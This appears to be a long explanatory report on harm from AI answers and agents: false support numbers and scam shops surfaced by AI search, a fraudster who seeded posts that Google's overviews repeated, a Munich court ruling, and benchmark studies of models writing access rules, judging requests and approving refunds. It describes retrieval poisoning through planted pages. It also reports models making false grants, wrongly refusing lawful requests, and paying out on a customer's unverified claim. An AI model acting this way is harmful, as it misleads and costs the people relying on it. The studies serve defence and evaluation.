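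One case shows why people search online for a customer service number. Marcia Hannon was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six travelers in their 70s and 80s when Swiss International Air Lines changed a flight and left them too little time to change planes. The phone number on their tickets was disconnected. The airline's online chat showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour she had not moved up. She then searched Google, called the number it displayed and reached someone at once.

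The man who answered offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He sent Hannon an authorization form with the airline's logo, and she signed it. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a company unrelated to Swiss. She reported it as fraud, and American Express, which had already flagged the charge as suspicious, blocked it.

The case is good evidence about how the fraud works. It is weaker evidence about AI's part in it, because the number may have come from the ordinary search results rather than an AI answer. The card company stopped the payment even though Hannon had approved it, which shows the value of a check that does not depend on what the customer believes. Couch-Friedman adds that banks sometimes absorb such losses to avoid a long investigation, but refund customers less often than they used to.

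### Risky shops

AI answers can include fraudulent shops as well as false phone numbers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots questions about roughly 151 brands, including where to buy each brand and what its regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, had taken over the identity of a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

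| Product | Answers that showed a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. ChatGPT had the highest share of warnings, at 24 percent of such answers.

Small brands and questions about regional websites produced more risky results. This may be because fewer genuine pages compete for retrieval, as with a private company rule that only one document contains. Podqi's results show that the problem persisted in leading products at the end of 2026, but its rates depend on the questions and brands it chose, so they don't estimate how often ordinary shoppers see a scam.

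### A false identity that Google repeated

In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love and Taylor Chan with wire fraud and conspiracy. According to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, Love met women through dating apps and often posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player, while Chan posed as his financial adviser. They allegedly persuaded the women to put money into investments that did not exist, and received about $1.3 million. Investigators have identified 26 victims in four states. No court has convicted either man.

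Some of the women tried to check Love's story by searching for him online. According to the criminal complaint, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a genuine 49ers player because of his false posts on social media.

The connection to AI Overviews comes from Love's own posts; the complaint does not name the feature in that passage. In one post, first reported by the Los Angeles Times, he shared screenshots of an overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. Defector reports that in a video he showed two screenshots of a Google AI result and told viewers, "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google."

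Love posted the lie, Google's system retrieved and paraphrased it, and Love then presented the result as independent confirmation. Checking the answer against the retrieved posts would not have caught the lie, because the posts supported it, but checking it against the 49ers' published roster would have.

AI Overviews may have contributed to little of the $1.3 million loss, though the amount is unknown. According to the prosecutors, the scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google made AI Overviews generally available in the United States. Love also showed victims invented bank balances, displayed a lavish lifestyle and brought Chan into video calls about supposed profits. The prosecutors' press release does not mention AI. Headlines that implicate Google's software in the whole fraud therefore overstate the evidence, but the complaint supports the narrower claim that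 AI answers reassured some people who had become suspicious.

### Why these errors are useful to criminals

An ordinary page of search results contains clues about who is behind each claim. A traveler who sees an airline's phone number on a university's website, or two different numbers for the same airline, has reason to hesitate. An AI answer that gives only one number hides both clues. It may link to its sources, but the Pew study of Google searches found that people seldom open them.

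Comparing sources doesn't help much if the same group wrote them all. Lasker told Globes that people have learned to distrust links in emails and text messages, but that a number from an AI engine seems entirely trustworthy when several sources confirm it. A criminal can supply those sources by planting many copies. The copies also undermine any software that treats agreement among retrieved passages as evidence.

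Criminals also benefit from predictability. They can expect travelers to ask for an airline's phone number, and they can test which nonexistent package names a model tends to generate. One planted page or registered name can then reach everyone who asks the same question. A random mistake about an obscure subject would be useless to them, even if it were more common.

The same weakness could affect company payments to suppliers. Many firms tell employees to confirm changed bank details by calling the supplier. If an employee gets the phone number from an AI answer based on a planted page, the call goes to the criminal and makes the fraud more convincing. Employees can avoid this by taking the number from an existing contract or supplier record.

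### The companies' replies

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings to Google, OpenAI and some of the affected brands. According to Globes, most of the brands replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the matter was neither their responsibility nor within their power to fix. Google classified misleading AI output as "out of scope" for its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

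Google's reply is somewhat reasonable, since such programs usually pay for flaws in software, and here the software may have accurately repeated a false page. The reply also concerns only a reward program, so Google may still act against false numbers in other ways. But it leaves people with no obvious place to send these reports, and OWASP's list treats credible false output as a vulnerability.

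OpenAI's reply is weaker. Answers do vary, as Xu and colleagues found when they repeated searches on different dates, but a false number that appears in one answer out of 50 will still reach many people when millions ask. Because answers vary, it makes sense to repeat the question many times and measure how often the false number appears.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has taken a stricter view of Google's responsibility. Two Munich publishing companies complained about an AI Overview that appeared in searches for the company's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the business of luring customers into subscription traps, citing phone calls that had never taken place, sending unexpected bills and often changing its name. It ended with advice for victims.

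Retrieval contributed to the error. The overview's top source was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publishers. The model had attributed facts about that company to the publishers. The publishers complained on February 2, 2026, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text. On February 24, Google asked them for more information. The overview later changed to warn readers not to confuse the two businesses.

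On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the publishers had requested (LG München I, 2026). Google must stop spreading the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it must pay 80 percent of the court costs. The press reported the judgment in June.

Earlier German case law protects search engines from direct liability for pages they merely list. The judges gave several reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews:

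- The overview presented its findings in its own words and under its own headings.
- Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on, even if it can't investigate whether those pages are true.
- People need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.

The judges also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation.

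Google replied that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the fact that users can disprove a claim does not excuse whoever makes it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people understand without reading the article. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) quotes the court's description of the overview as "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content". Readers therefore had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly when it refused to treat a link to the correct policy as a defense.

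Google announced an appeal, and according to Connor, a spokesperson said that the vast majority of overviews provide accurate information. The company's statement repeated the argument the court had rejected, that people "can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a commentary on the University of Oxford's law blog, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The reach of that theory is uncertain because this was an interim decision by a regional court, and it concerned companies' reputations, not fraud. An injunction stops a false claim from being repeated but doesn't compensate anyone who has lost money by believing it.

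A planted phone number would also test the court's reasoning. Unlike the accusations in the overview about the publishers, a planted number does appear in the source, so Google could argue that it only passed on someone else's claim. A company could reply that Google had presented the number in its own words as the official one. The argument that Google can compare an overview with its sources would be much weaker here, because the comparison would find no error.

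### Frequency and the comparison with ordinary search

Case reports show that a kind of loss can happen, but not how often it does. A simple formula shows what is missing:

victims = N × s × a × (1 − b)

Here, N is the number of people who ask a question, s is the share who receive a false answer, a is the share of those who act on it, and b is the share of these attempts that somebody stops, as American Express did for Hannon. Podqi's test estimates s for one set of shopping questions. For support numbers, the reports describe some victims but give none of the four quantities. One hundred known victims could mean one victim per million questions or one per thousand, depending on how many people asked and how many victims never came forward.

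The reports are also a selective sample. Journalists look for new kinds of fraud, and companies such as Netcraft and Aurascape sell protection against the dangers they describe. Other cases may go unreported because many victims never learn where a false phone number came from, and a caller who only overpaid may not know there was a fraud.

The cases also do not show whether people would have been safer with ordinary search. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted false support numbers in Google Search for years, and the complaint in the 49ers case mentions search engines alongside artificial intelligence. Landymore accepts that criminals can manipulate traditional search too, but argues that chatbots are worse because they present their answers as definitive and reveal little about how they reached them. The experiments on trust make this plausible, but they did not measure losses.

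AI answers could increase losses by making people more likely to call a false phone number, or reduce them if the model filters out planted pages that an ordinary search would show. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the model and a search engine on the same day, record how often the most prominent phone number was false, and test how many people would call it.

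## Tests of models that write or apply access rules

With few real cases public, the best evidence on how models handle access rules comes from controlled tests.

An access rule specifies a subject (who is asking), a resource (what they want to use), an action such as opening or editing, and often conditions, such as office hours or a manager's approval. Most systems refuse by default, so a request succeeds only if some rule permits it. In many systems, a rule that forbids something overrides every rule that permits it. A program called the enforcement point intercepts each request, sends it to a policy engine that applies the rules, and carries out the engine's decision. The engine needs its rules in a formal language such as Rego or Cedar.

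A company can use a language model to translate a written access policy into formal rules before any requests arrive, or it can have the model judge each request. A mistranslated rule affects every later request it covers, but people and software can check the rule before it takes effect. A model that judges requests makes a new decision each time, and nobody can check those decisions in advance.

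### Rules that compile but do not forbid

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, September 2026) compared two ways of translating 372 English access rules into Rego. The simpler way gave a Claude model one prompt per rule. The model returned code for only 77 of the rules, and some of that code had dangerous gaps.

| Kind of rule | Fault | Single prompt | Stepwise method |
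|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | No correct rule that forbids the action | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| Ownership, such as "their own records" | Ownership condition missing | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| Status, such as "pending" | Status condition missing | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

The groups are too small to show much more than that these faults occur. Five out of eight is compatible with a true rate between about 31 and 86 percent.

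A missing ownership condition turns "patients may view their own records" into permission to view everyone's. The fault in the denials is harder to see. For the sentence "Contractors may not open the payroll folder", it would look like this:

```
package payroll

default allow := false
```

This is valid Rego. The last line refuses any request that no rule allows, but nothing in the file forbids contractors in particular. On its own the file refuses everybody, so it looks safe. The fault has consequences once somebody adds the policy's other rule:

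```
allow if input.user.team == "payroll"
```

A contractor who works in the payroll team can now open the folder. The policy also needed an active ban, and an enforcement point that gives the ban priority:

```
deny if input.user.type == "contractor"
```

A compiler checks only that the text is a valid program, and a linter checks its style, so neither compares the code with the English sentence. Even a test can miss the fault, because a contractor's request to the first file alone is correctly refused, but for the wrong reason.

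The stepwise method divides the work:

1. A model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from the sentence.
2. Software checks these parts against the company's list of valid names, and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing.
3. The model writes the rule using only names from that list.
4. Software compiles and lints the rule and returns any errors to the model, up to three times.
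5. Fixed checks look for words about ownership or status in the original sentence and make sure that the rule has a matching condition.
6. Software runs one test that the rule should allow and one that it should refuse.

This method produced a rule that passed all the automatic checks for 50.3 percent of the sentences, compared with 15.3 percent for the single prompt. Most of the gain came from attempting more sentences. Of the 130 additional successes, 117 were for sentences where the single prompt returned nothing. On the 77 sentences that both methods attempted, this method succeeded on 90.9 percent and the single prompt on 74.0 percent.

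Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing these checks does not prove that a rule has the intended meaning. The tests come from the same extracted parts as the rule, so if the model misreads the sentence in the first step, the rule and its tests can contain the same mistake.

### How often the newest models get a whole policy right

A stricter check uses a solver, a program that reasons about every possible request instead of trying a few. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had models write Cedar policies for 375 scenarios and compared each policy P with reference policies R. Two of the checks were

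ceiling: allowed(P) ⊆ allowed(R)

floor: allowed(R) ⊆ allowed(P)

The ceiling is the most access the policy may permit, and the floor is the least. For the payroll folder, a ceiling would exclude all contractors, and a floor would require access for the payroll team's employees. When a policy breaks one of these limits, the solver can usually produce a request that shows the error.

| Model, one attempt | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
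|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on this task | 99.2% | 46.9% |

The two commercial models passed over 70 percent of the individual checks on average, but a policy failed if it failed any one check. A single error can be enough to allow access that should be denied. In an example from the study, finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the request comes from the office network. A natural draft puts the network exception in a separate rule, which also removes the limit on hours, so a manager at the office could pay an invoice at midnight.

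The small Qwen model did best after training on about 5,400 verified examples. Its test scenarios came from the same 44 templates as its training examples, so it may do worse on a real company's policies.

Another approach is to agree on what the requirements mean before the model writes the policy. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits the written requirements into small conditions, which a person or another model approves one at a time. Software combines the approved conditions into lower and upper limits on what the policy may allow, and the model revises its draft until the solver finds no violation. In 178 of 200 cases, the resulting policy allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared one, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. These tasks differ from those in the RAISE test, so the success rates aren't comparable.

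### Translating rules back into English

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, November 2026) describes a way to check a rule's meaning by translating the rule back into English. A model first fills in a fixed form for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A compiler that contains no model turns the form into a formal rule. A template then writes the rule as an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original sentence states that rule. If the answer is no, a person reviews the rule before the company enforces it.

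To test the check, the researchers inserted 650 errors into existing sets of rules. It found 94.6 percent of them.

| Inserted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong automatic response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong actor | 120 | 95.0% |
| Resource too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

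The structural checks in the researchers' earlier system had found only 9.2 percent of the errors that made access too broad, such as granting access to a patient's whole record instead of one identifier. The new check also raised few false alarms, flagging 2.3 percent of 610 correct permissions.

Real errors were somewhat harder to find. The system translated 714 sentences from public software requirements and made errors in 31. The model's check and five simple software checks together flagged 75 sentences, including 26 of the 31. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would read about one in ten, and a third of those would have no problem at all.

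The check missed five of the 31 errors, including three of the four in which a rule had lost a condition. The numbers are tiny, but the weakness is plausible because "contractors may open the folder" closely resembles "contractors may open the folder with approval". Losing a condition is also dangerous because it usually grants too much access.

A rule can lose its condition even after a correct translation. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, NIST's reference software for this type of access control. The software cannot test conditions, so 98 of 715 permissions in the ordinary export applied at all times. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out and lists them for another program to check.

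### Showing a reviewer what changed

All these methods rely on somebody to review rules, and people find formal rules hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, showed 41 students and software engineers two cloud storage policies that looked different but allowed the same access. Only 16 people correctly answered that changing from one policy to the other removed no access. With the PolicySummarizer tool, 38 people answered correctly.

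The tool finds the requests that only the first policy allows, then those that only the second allows. For the two payroll policies, the first set would be requests from contractors with written approval from the head of payroll. The second set would be empty, so a reviewer could see that the new policy only removes access.

The exact result can be thousands of characters long, so a language model shortens it. Software then measures the overlap between the set X that the exact description covers and the set Y that the short one covers:

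J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

A score of 1 means that the short description and the exact version match within the length limit used for counting. If the score falls below a threshold that the user has set, the tool returns the exact version. This safeguard is necessary because the short description of what an edited policy newly allowed scored 1 in 88 percent of cases but 0 in 7 percent.

The tool has been tested only on resources, and its output is a pattern such as a file path with wildcards, so the tool would need an extension to describe contractors in plain words. Everyone in the user study did the task with the raw policies first and then repeated it with the tool, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

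The study also shows why a model's explanation is a poor substitute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, described 587 Amazon cloud policies fluently and consistently. But when asked whether a policy would allow or refuse particular requests, they were right only 59 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were from 2025, and newer ones do better on some tests of this kind.

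### Models that judge each request

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models follow permissions or just react to how risky an action sounds. Within each of its 50 scenarios, the action stayed the same and only the evidence about permission changed. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. Each scenario had two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a model that always allows or always refuses would be right half the time. Three security experts labeled the 200 versions and initially agreed on 186.

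The table shows the results for 40 of the scenarios. They include 80 lawful requests and 80 forbidden ones.

| Reviewer | False grants | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 |

Two reviewers made no errors, but several products made to check the safety of AI systems did badly. Qwen3Guard let almost everything through because it screens for harmful content and does not take a company's policy into account.

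Some requests were refused only because software could not read the model's output. When asked to set out its findings in a structured format, Qwen3.5-9B made no false grants but approved only 10 of the 80 lawful requests. It correctly refused 22 of the 80 forbidden requests, and the other 58 failed because the output was unreadable. Forcing the output into a valid format raised the lawful approvals to 71, still with no false grants, so a company that counted only blocked attacks would have rated the two versions equally.

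The answers also varied between runs. In three runs with the same settings, Qwen3.5-9B made 3, 0 and 14 false grants when asked directly for a decision. A policy engine always gives the same answer for the same rules and records.

### What a second reviewer adds

In a second test, Jing and colleagues used 1,215 requests governed by formal policies. The policies allowed 767 of the requests and forbade 448. The researchers then combined reviewers and required all of them to approve a request.

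| Reviewers | False grants (of 448) | Lawful requests refused (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and 27B | 1 | 119 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 181 |
| All three | 0 | 265 |

(A few of the refusals that involve Safeguard were responses with no usable decision.)

An additional reviewer with a veto can remove false grants but cannot correct false denials. Adding the 27B model to the 9B model prevented 260 false grants but blocked 8 more lawful requests. Adding Safeguard to the 27B model prevented only one false grant but blocked 171 more lawful requests. In that case, the 27B model had let a man named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

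Whether the second exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error and on π, the share of requests that are forbidden. Safeguard pays for itself if a false grant costs more than this many times as much as a refused lawful request:

((1 − π)/π) × 171 × 448/767

With the test's own mix of requests, that is 171 times. If 1 percent of requests are forbidden, it is about 9,900 times. This estimate rests on a single false grant, so the true figure could be very different. Jing and colleagues also expect false denials to frustrate users into switching the reviewer off or granting broader permissions, which creates another security risk.

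The 27B model wrote about 2,900 tokens per request to reach 99.1 percent accuracy. The correct answers in this second test came from the policy engines themselves, so a company that already has formal rules can use the engine and avoid the model's errors. Models may be more useful where nobody has written formal rules. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) studies one such case, in which people describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences and a model decides which phone permissions each app should get.

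Both tests also supplied the right policy and evidence with every request. A RAG system has to find them first, and it may return an outdated policy.

### Why LLMAC scored higher

In *LLMAC* (February 2026), Zisad and Hasan propose a single model to replace several traditional kinds of access control. The model, a version of Mistral 7B trained on decisions for a university homework system, was 98.5 percent accurate. Among the traditional methods, rules based on roles were 14.5 percent accurate, permissions set by a file's owner were 27.5 percent accurate, and rules based on attributes such as department or location were 58.5 percent accurate.

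The homework system has only seven rules, such as a requirement for two reviews before grading. Software generated 10,000 requests and calculated the right answers from those rules, and the researchers trained the model on a tenth of the data. The model was therefore tested on the same seven rules it had seen applied many times in training. In the test by Jing and colleagues, by contrast, the models had to read and apply a policy supplied with each request. LLMAC's result is better evidence that a model can learn a few fixed rules than that it can apply a new one. If a company changed its payroll policy, a model trained this way could keep applying the old version until somebody retrained it.

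The comparison with traditional methods is also misleading. The role-based system scored 14.5 percent, while a coin toss would average 50 percent, which suggests that the system lacked the information it needed. The right answers came from a program that was itself a conventional set of rules, so by definition it made no mistakes.

Zisad and Hasan present LLMAC's plain-English explanations as an advantage for audits. One refusal came with the explanation "Homework already submitted or user not the author." This restates the rule, so the student cannot tell which of the two reasons applied.

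### Two designs for the payroll folder

Suppose a contractor asks the company's assistant for access to the payroll folder. In the first design, the assistant searches the knowledge base, writes an answer, and opens the folder if the answer is yes. If the model invents an exception for contractors who have signed a confidentiality agreement, the contractor gets access.

In the second design, the model has no power to grant access:

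1. When the payroll policy changes, a model drafts the formal rule. Software checks the draft, and the head of payroll approves it.
2. When a request arrives, the enforcement point takes the person's identity from the login system and their status from current staff records. It ignores anything that the person or the model has written about them.
3. The policy engine applies the approved rules and refuses the contractor.
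4. The model receives the decision and the rule behind it, and explains them to the contractor.

| What goes wrong | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents an exception in its answer | Contractor gets in | Refused, though the explanation may be wrong |
| The search returns the withdrawn policy | Contractor may get in | Refused under the approved rule |
| Someone plants a page that grants access | Contractor may get in | Refused, unless the page becomes the source of a new rule |
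| A person approves a draft without the ban on contractors | No such step | **Contractors in the payroll team get in every time** |
| Staff records list the contractor as an employee of the payroll team | May get in | **Gets in** |

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to have the systems that carry out an action authorize it, instead of letting a model decide what is allowed. It also recommends checking every request against the security policy.

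Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a version of this design for AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on March 3. A developer describes a rule in English, and AWS uses a language model to draft it in Cedar. AWS then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A gateway outside the agent's code applies the rules to every request the agent makes to a tool, without involving the model that drafted them.

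### Errors that the second design leaves

The most serious remaining risk is a wrong rule that a person has approved. A policy engine applies the rule to every request, and the log records each wrongly granted request as a correct decision. Reviewers may miss errors that are hard to see in the code, such as the exception that allows payments at midnight, so they should see a list of who gains and loses access alongside the code or a model's summary of it.

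The list can still be misleading if the vocabulary is wrong. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who wants to share an unreleased album with her band. If the system records only the role "band member", and not which band, members of other bands can download the album too. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can reveal the mistake. The payroll rule has the same weakness if the staff records don't distinguish contractors from employees.

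A model's wrong explanation can also lead people to get around the engine's decision. Suppose the engine refuses to open the folder for the contractor, but the model wrongly adds that the head of payroll can approve an exception. The head of payroll may trust this and ask an administrator to change the contractor's status in the staff records. The engine will then open the folder because the contractor's new status meets the rule. A company can reduce this risk by displaying a fixed explanation of each rule, written by the policy's owner, and letting the model answer only general questions about the rule.

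Before enforcing a new rule, a company can run it alongside the old one. AWS's service has a log-only mode that records what the rules would have decided without blocking anything. From the log, the company can see whether the payroll team would lose access, but it won't see that contractors could get in unless one of them tries during the trial. To find that error, the company needs a solver, which also covers requests that nobody has made.

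## Tests of models that approve payments and refunds

An access decision is a yes or a no, but a payment decision also has to get the amount, recipient and timing right. An error costs money as soon as the payment goes out, and the payer can't always get it back.

### From a policy document to a changed account

An agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, give the example of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks a bank's agent to freeze a card. The agent should work as follows:

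1. It reads the request and searches the bank's policy documents for the rules on lost cards.
2. It looks up the card and its recent transactions.
3. It concludes that the rules require the bank to cancel this card instead of freezing it.
4. It calls a tool, and the bank's software cancels the card.

A tool call is a short piece of structured text, such as `refund(account="4417", amount=50.00)`. The model generates it like any other text, so it can get a digit wrong. The software that receives the call may also carry out something the rules forbid, because an operation can be technically possible but still against policy (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026).

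A model can give a polite, accurate-sounding reply and still make a wrong payment. Some benchmarks therefore compare the account records after the conversation with those a correct agent would have left. The best known is τ-bench, which the AI customer service company Sierra launched in June 2024 and has since extended, most recently in *τ³-Bench*.

Shi and colleagues built the banking part of this family, which has 97 tasks and 698 policy documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Another model plays the customer. The agent can learn about 51 of its tools only from the documents, so many actions are unavailable until it finds the right page. Without any documents, agents passed about 2 percent of the tasks.

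Such a test is reliable only if its expected answers are correct. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in an early airline version have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Two reviewers who had not written the banking tasks checked every expected result for them.

### Scores and repeated success

In March 2026, the best agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the banking tasks on the first attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5 in later runs. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Some of this increase may come from changes to the test, since Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted revised tasks and a corrected grader in August. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the test from its main index, so the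 newest models may have no score.

A company that handles thousands of requests also needs to know whether an agent succeeds every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in s of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. GPT-5.5 had a pass^4 of 20.6 percent. If every task had been equally hard for it, four successes in a row would have occurred only 0.374⁴, or 2 percent, of the time. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks that it completed fairly reliably, and a company could look for those tasks and automate only them.

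*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four newer models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half the tasks, the agent received one assignment and worked alone. In the other half, a simulated employee supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions.

| Model | Working alone: attempts passed | Working alone: tasks passed 8 times out of 8 | With an employee: attempts passed | With an employee: tasks passed 8 times out of 8 |
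|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Each half has only 25 tasks, so most differences between the models could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol also helped grade the attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on about 98 percent of them. The small sample and choice of grader are less likely to explain the low consistency, since no model passed even a third of the tasks every time.

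These failure rates include errors other than wrong payments, such as recommending a slightly worse savings account or failing to update a note.

### Retrieval, misread rules and invented facts

Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document they needed, to separate search failures from reasoning failures. Claude Opus 4.5 then passed 39.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 24.7 percent when it had to search. Better retrieval would therefore have raised its pass rate by about 15 percentage points, but it still failed about 60 percent of the tasks even with the documents provided.

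The researchers also had language models explain the failed attempts and group the explanations. About 23 percent of failures involved poor searches or unjustified assumptions, such as that a customer who asked about referral bonuses meant credit cards. Another 14.5 percent came from rules or products that affect one another, 5 percent from doing things in the wrong order, and 4 percent from believing the customer. In one task, the bank's system listed a disputed charge as still under review. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes, and many agents paid out without checking.

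None of these groups covers only invented facts. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) offers a rough comparison from 20,682 question-answering failures by twenty models. Retrieval problems accounted for about 49 percent, misunderstanding for 45 percent and fabrication for 9 percent, with some overlap. Fabrication seems to be the smallest of the three problems, but an agent that assumes which account a customer means is also acting on an unsupported claim.

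In Rupawalla's test, agents often had the right facts and still moved the wrong amount. One task was to credit a merchant for two returned payments and charge a processing fee on each. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. When agents working alone made the right main decision, they still left required actions unfinished 30 percent of the time.

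### A wrong conclusion becomes the next step's input

Suppose a shop refunds orders within 30 days of purchase. An agent reads the policy and wrongly concludes that the period starts on delivery. It adds this conclusion to its working memory, searches for the delivery date, finds a record from 20 days ago and issues the refund. That record is accurate, and the refund follows logically from it. A checker that compares each step only with the one before it would catch the misread policy but find no fault in the later steps.

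Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, measured how well software can interrupt such chains. Mishra inserted errors into 1,500 runs of a question-answering agent built on GPT-4o, for example by replacing the top search result with a false document. The software compared every intermediate step with the evidence from the first search and checked for changes of meaning and unexplained rises in confidence. It reduced wrong final answers by 82.1 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for a checker that examined only the final answer.

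This protection added about 0.2 seconds per step and raised a false alarm in 5.3 percent of correct runs. An optional second model received only the question and the suspicious claim, and used a separate reference collection. It resolved 95.2 percent of the errors it received but doubled the amount of computing needed. Mishra's software also compares each step with a summary of the top three search results, but like other checks against retrieved text, it can still miss errors that come from a withdrawn policy or a planted page.

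Because Mishra inserted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often such chains occur naturally. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the records of research agents answering 100 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations. Between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of the agents' planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination. The researchers call this relatively rare. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that caused later ones occurred in the first third of the run.

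A low hallucination rate per step can still matter in a long task. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of being based on a hallucination, about 18 percent of 20-step runs would include at least one such step. But research agents write reports and don't move money, so the rate for payment agents could be quite different. For payments, these results mainly support checking the agent's reading of the policy before it looks up amounts and accounts.

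### When an approval pays

The rule for when a guess pays also applies to payments. Let B be the gain from a right approval, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the probability that approval is right, and suppose that refusing is worth nothing either way. A wrong approval then costs k = L/B times as much as a right one gains, so the earlier threshold of k/(k + 1) becomes

c ≥ L / (L + B)

Suppose a company gains $50 in saved work and customer goodwill from each valid refund it pays at once, and loses $4,950 on each invalid one. It needs

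c ≥ 4,950 / (4,950 + 50) = 0.99

The three commercial RAG products described earlier were right 97 to 98 percent of the time when they answered. The company would need 99 percent accuracy to break even. At 98 percent it would lose an average of $50 per approval, and at 97 percent it would lose $100. Those products answered short factual questions, so their accuracy on refunds could be higher or lower.

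Refusing a valid request often has a cost too, for example when an angry customer leaves. If that cost is R, the threshold falls to L/(L + B + R). An R of $50 lowers it by only one percentage point, to 98.0 percent.

### Average accuracy and the case at hand

The formula uses the probability for one request, but an accuracy figure is an average over many requests. In a hypothetical case, a model approves 1,000 refunds with the gains and losses above, and 98 percent of its approvals are right.

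| Requests | Number | Wrong approvals | Right | Result of paying them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 2 | 99.8% | +$35,000 |
| Unusual | 100 | 18 | 82.0% | −$85,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98.0% | −$50,000 |

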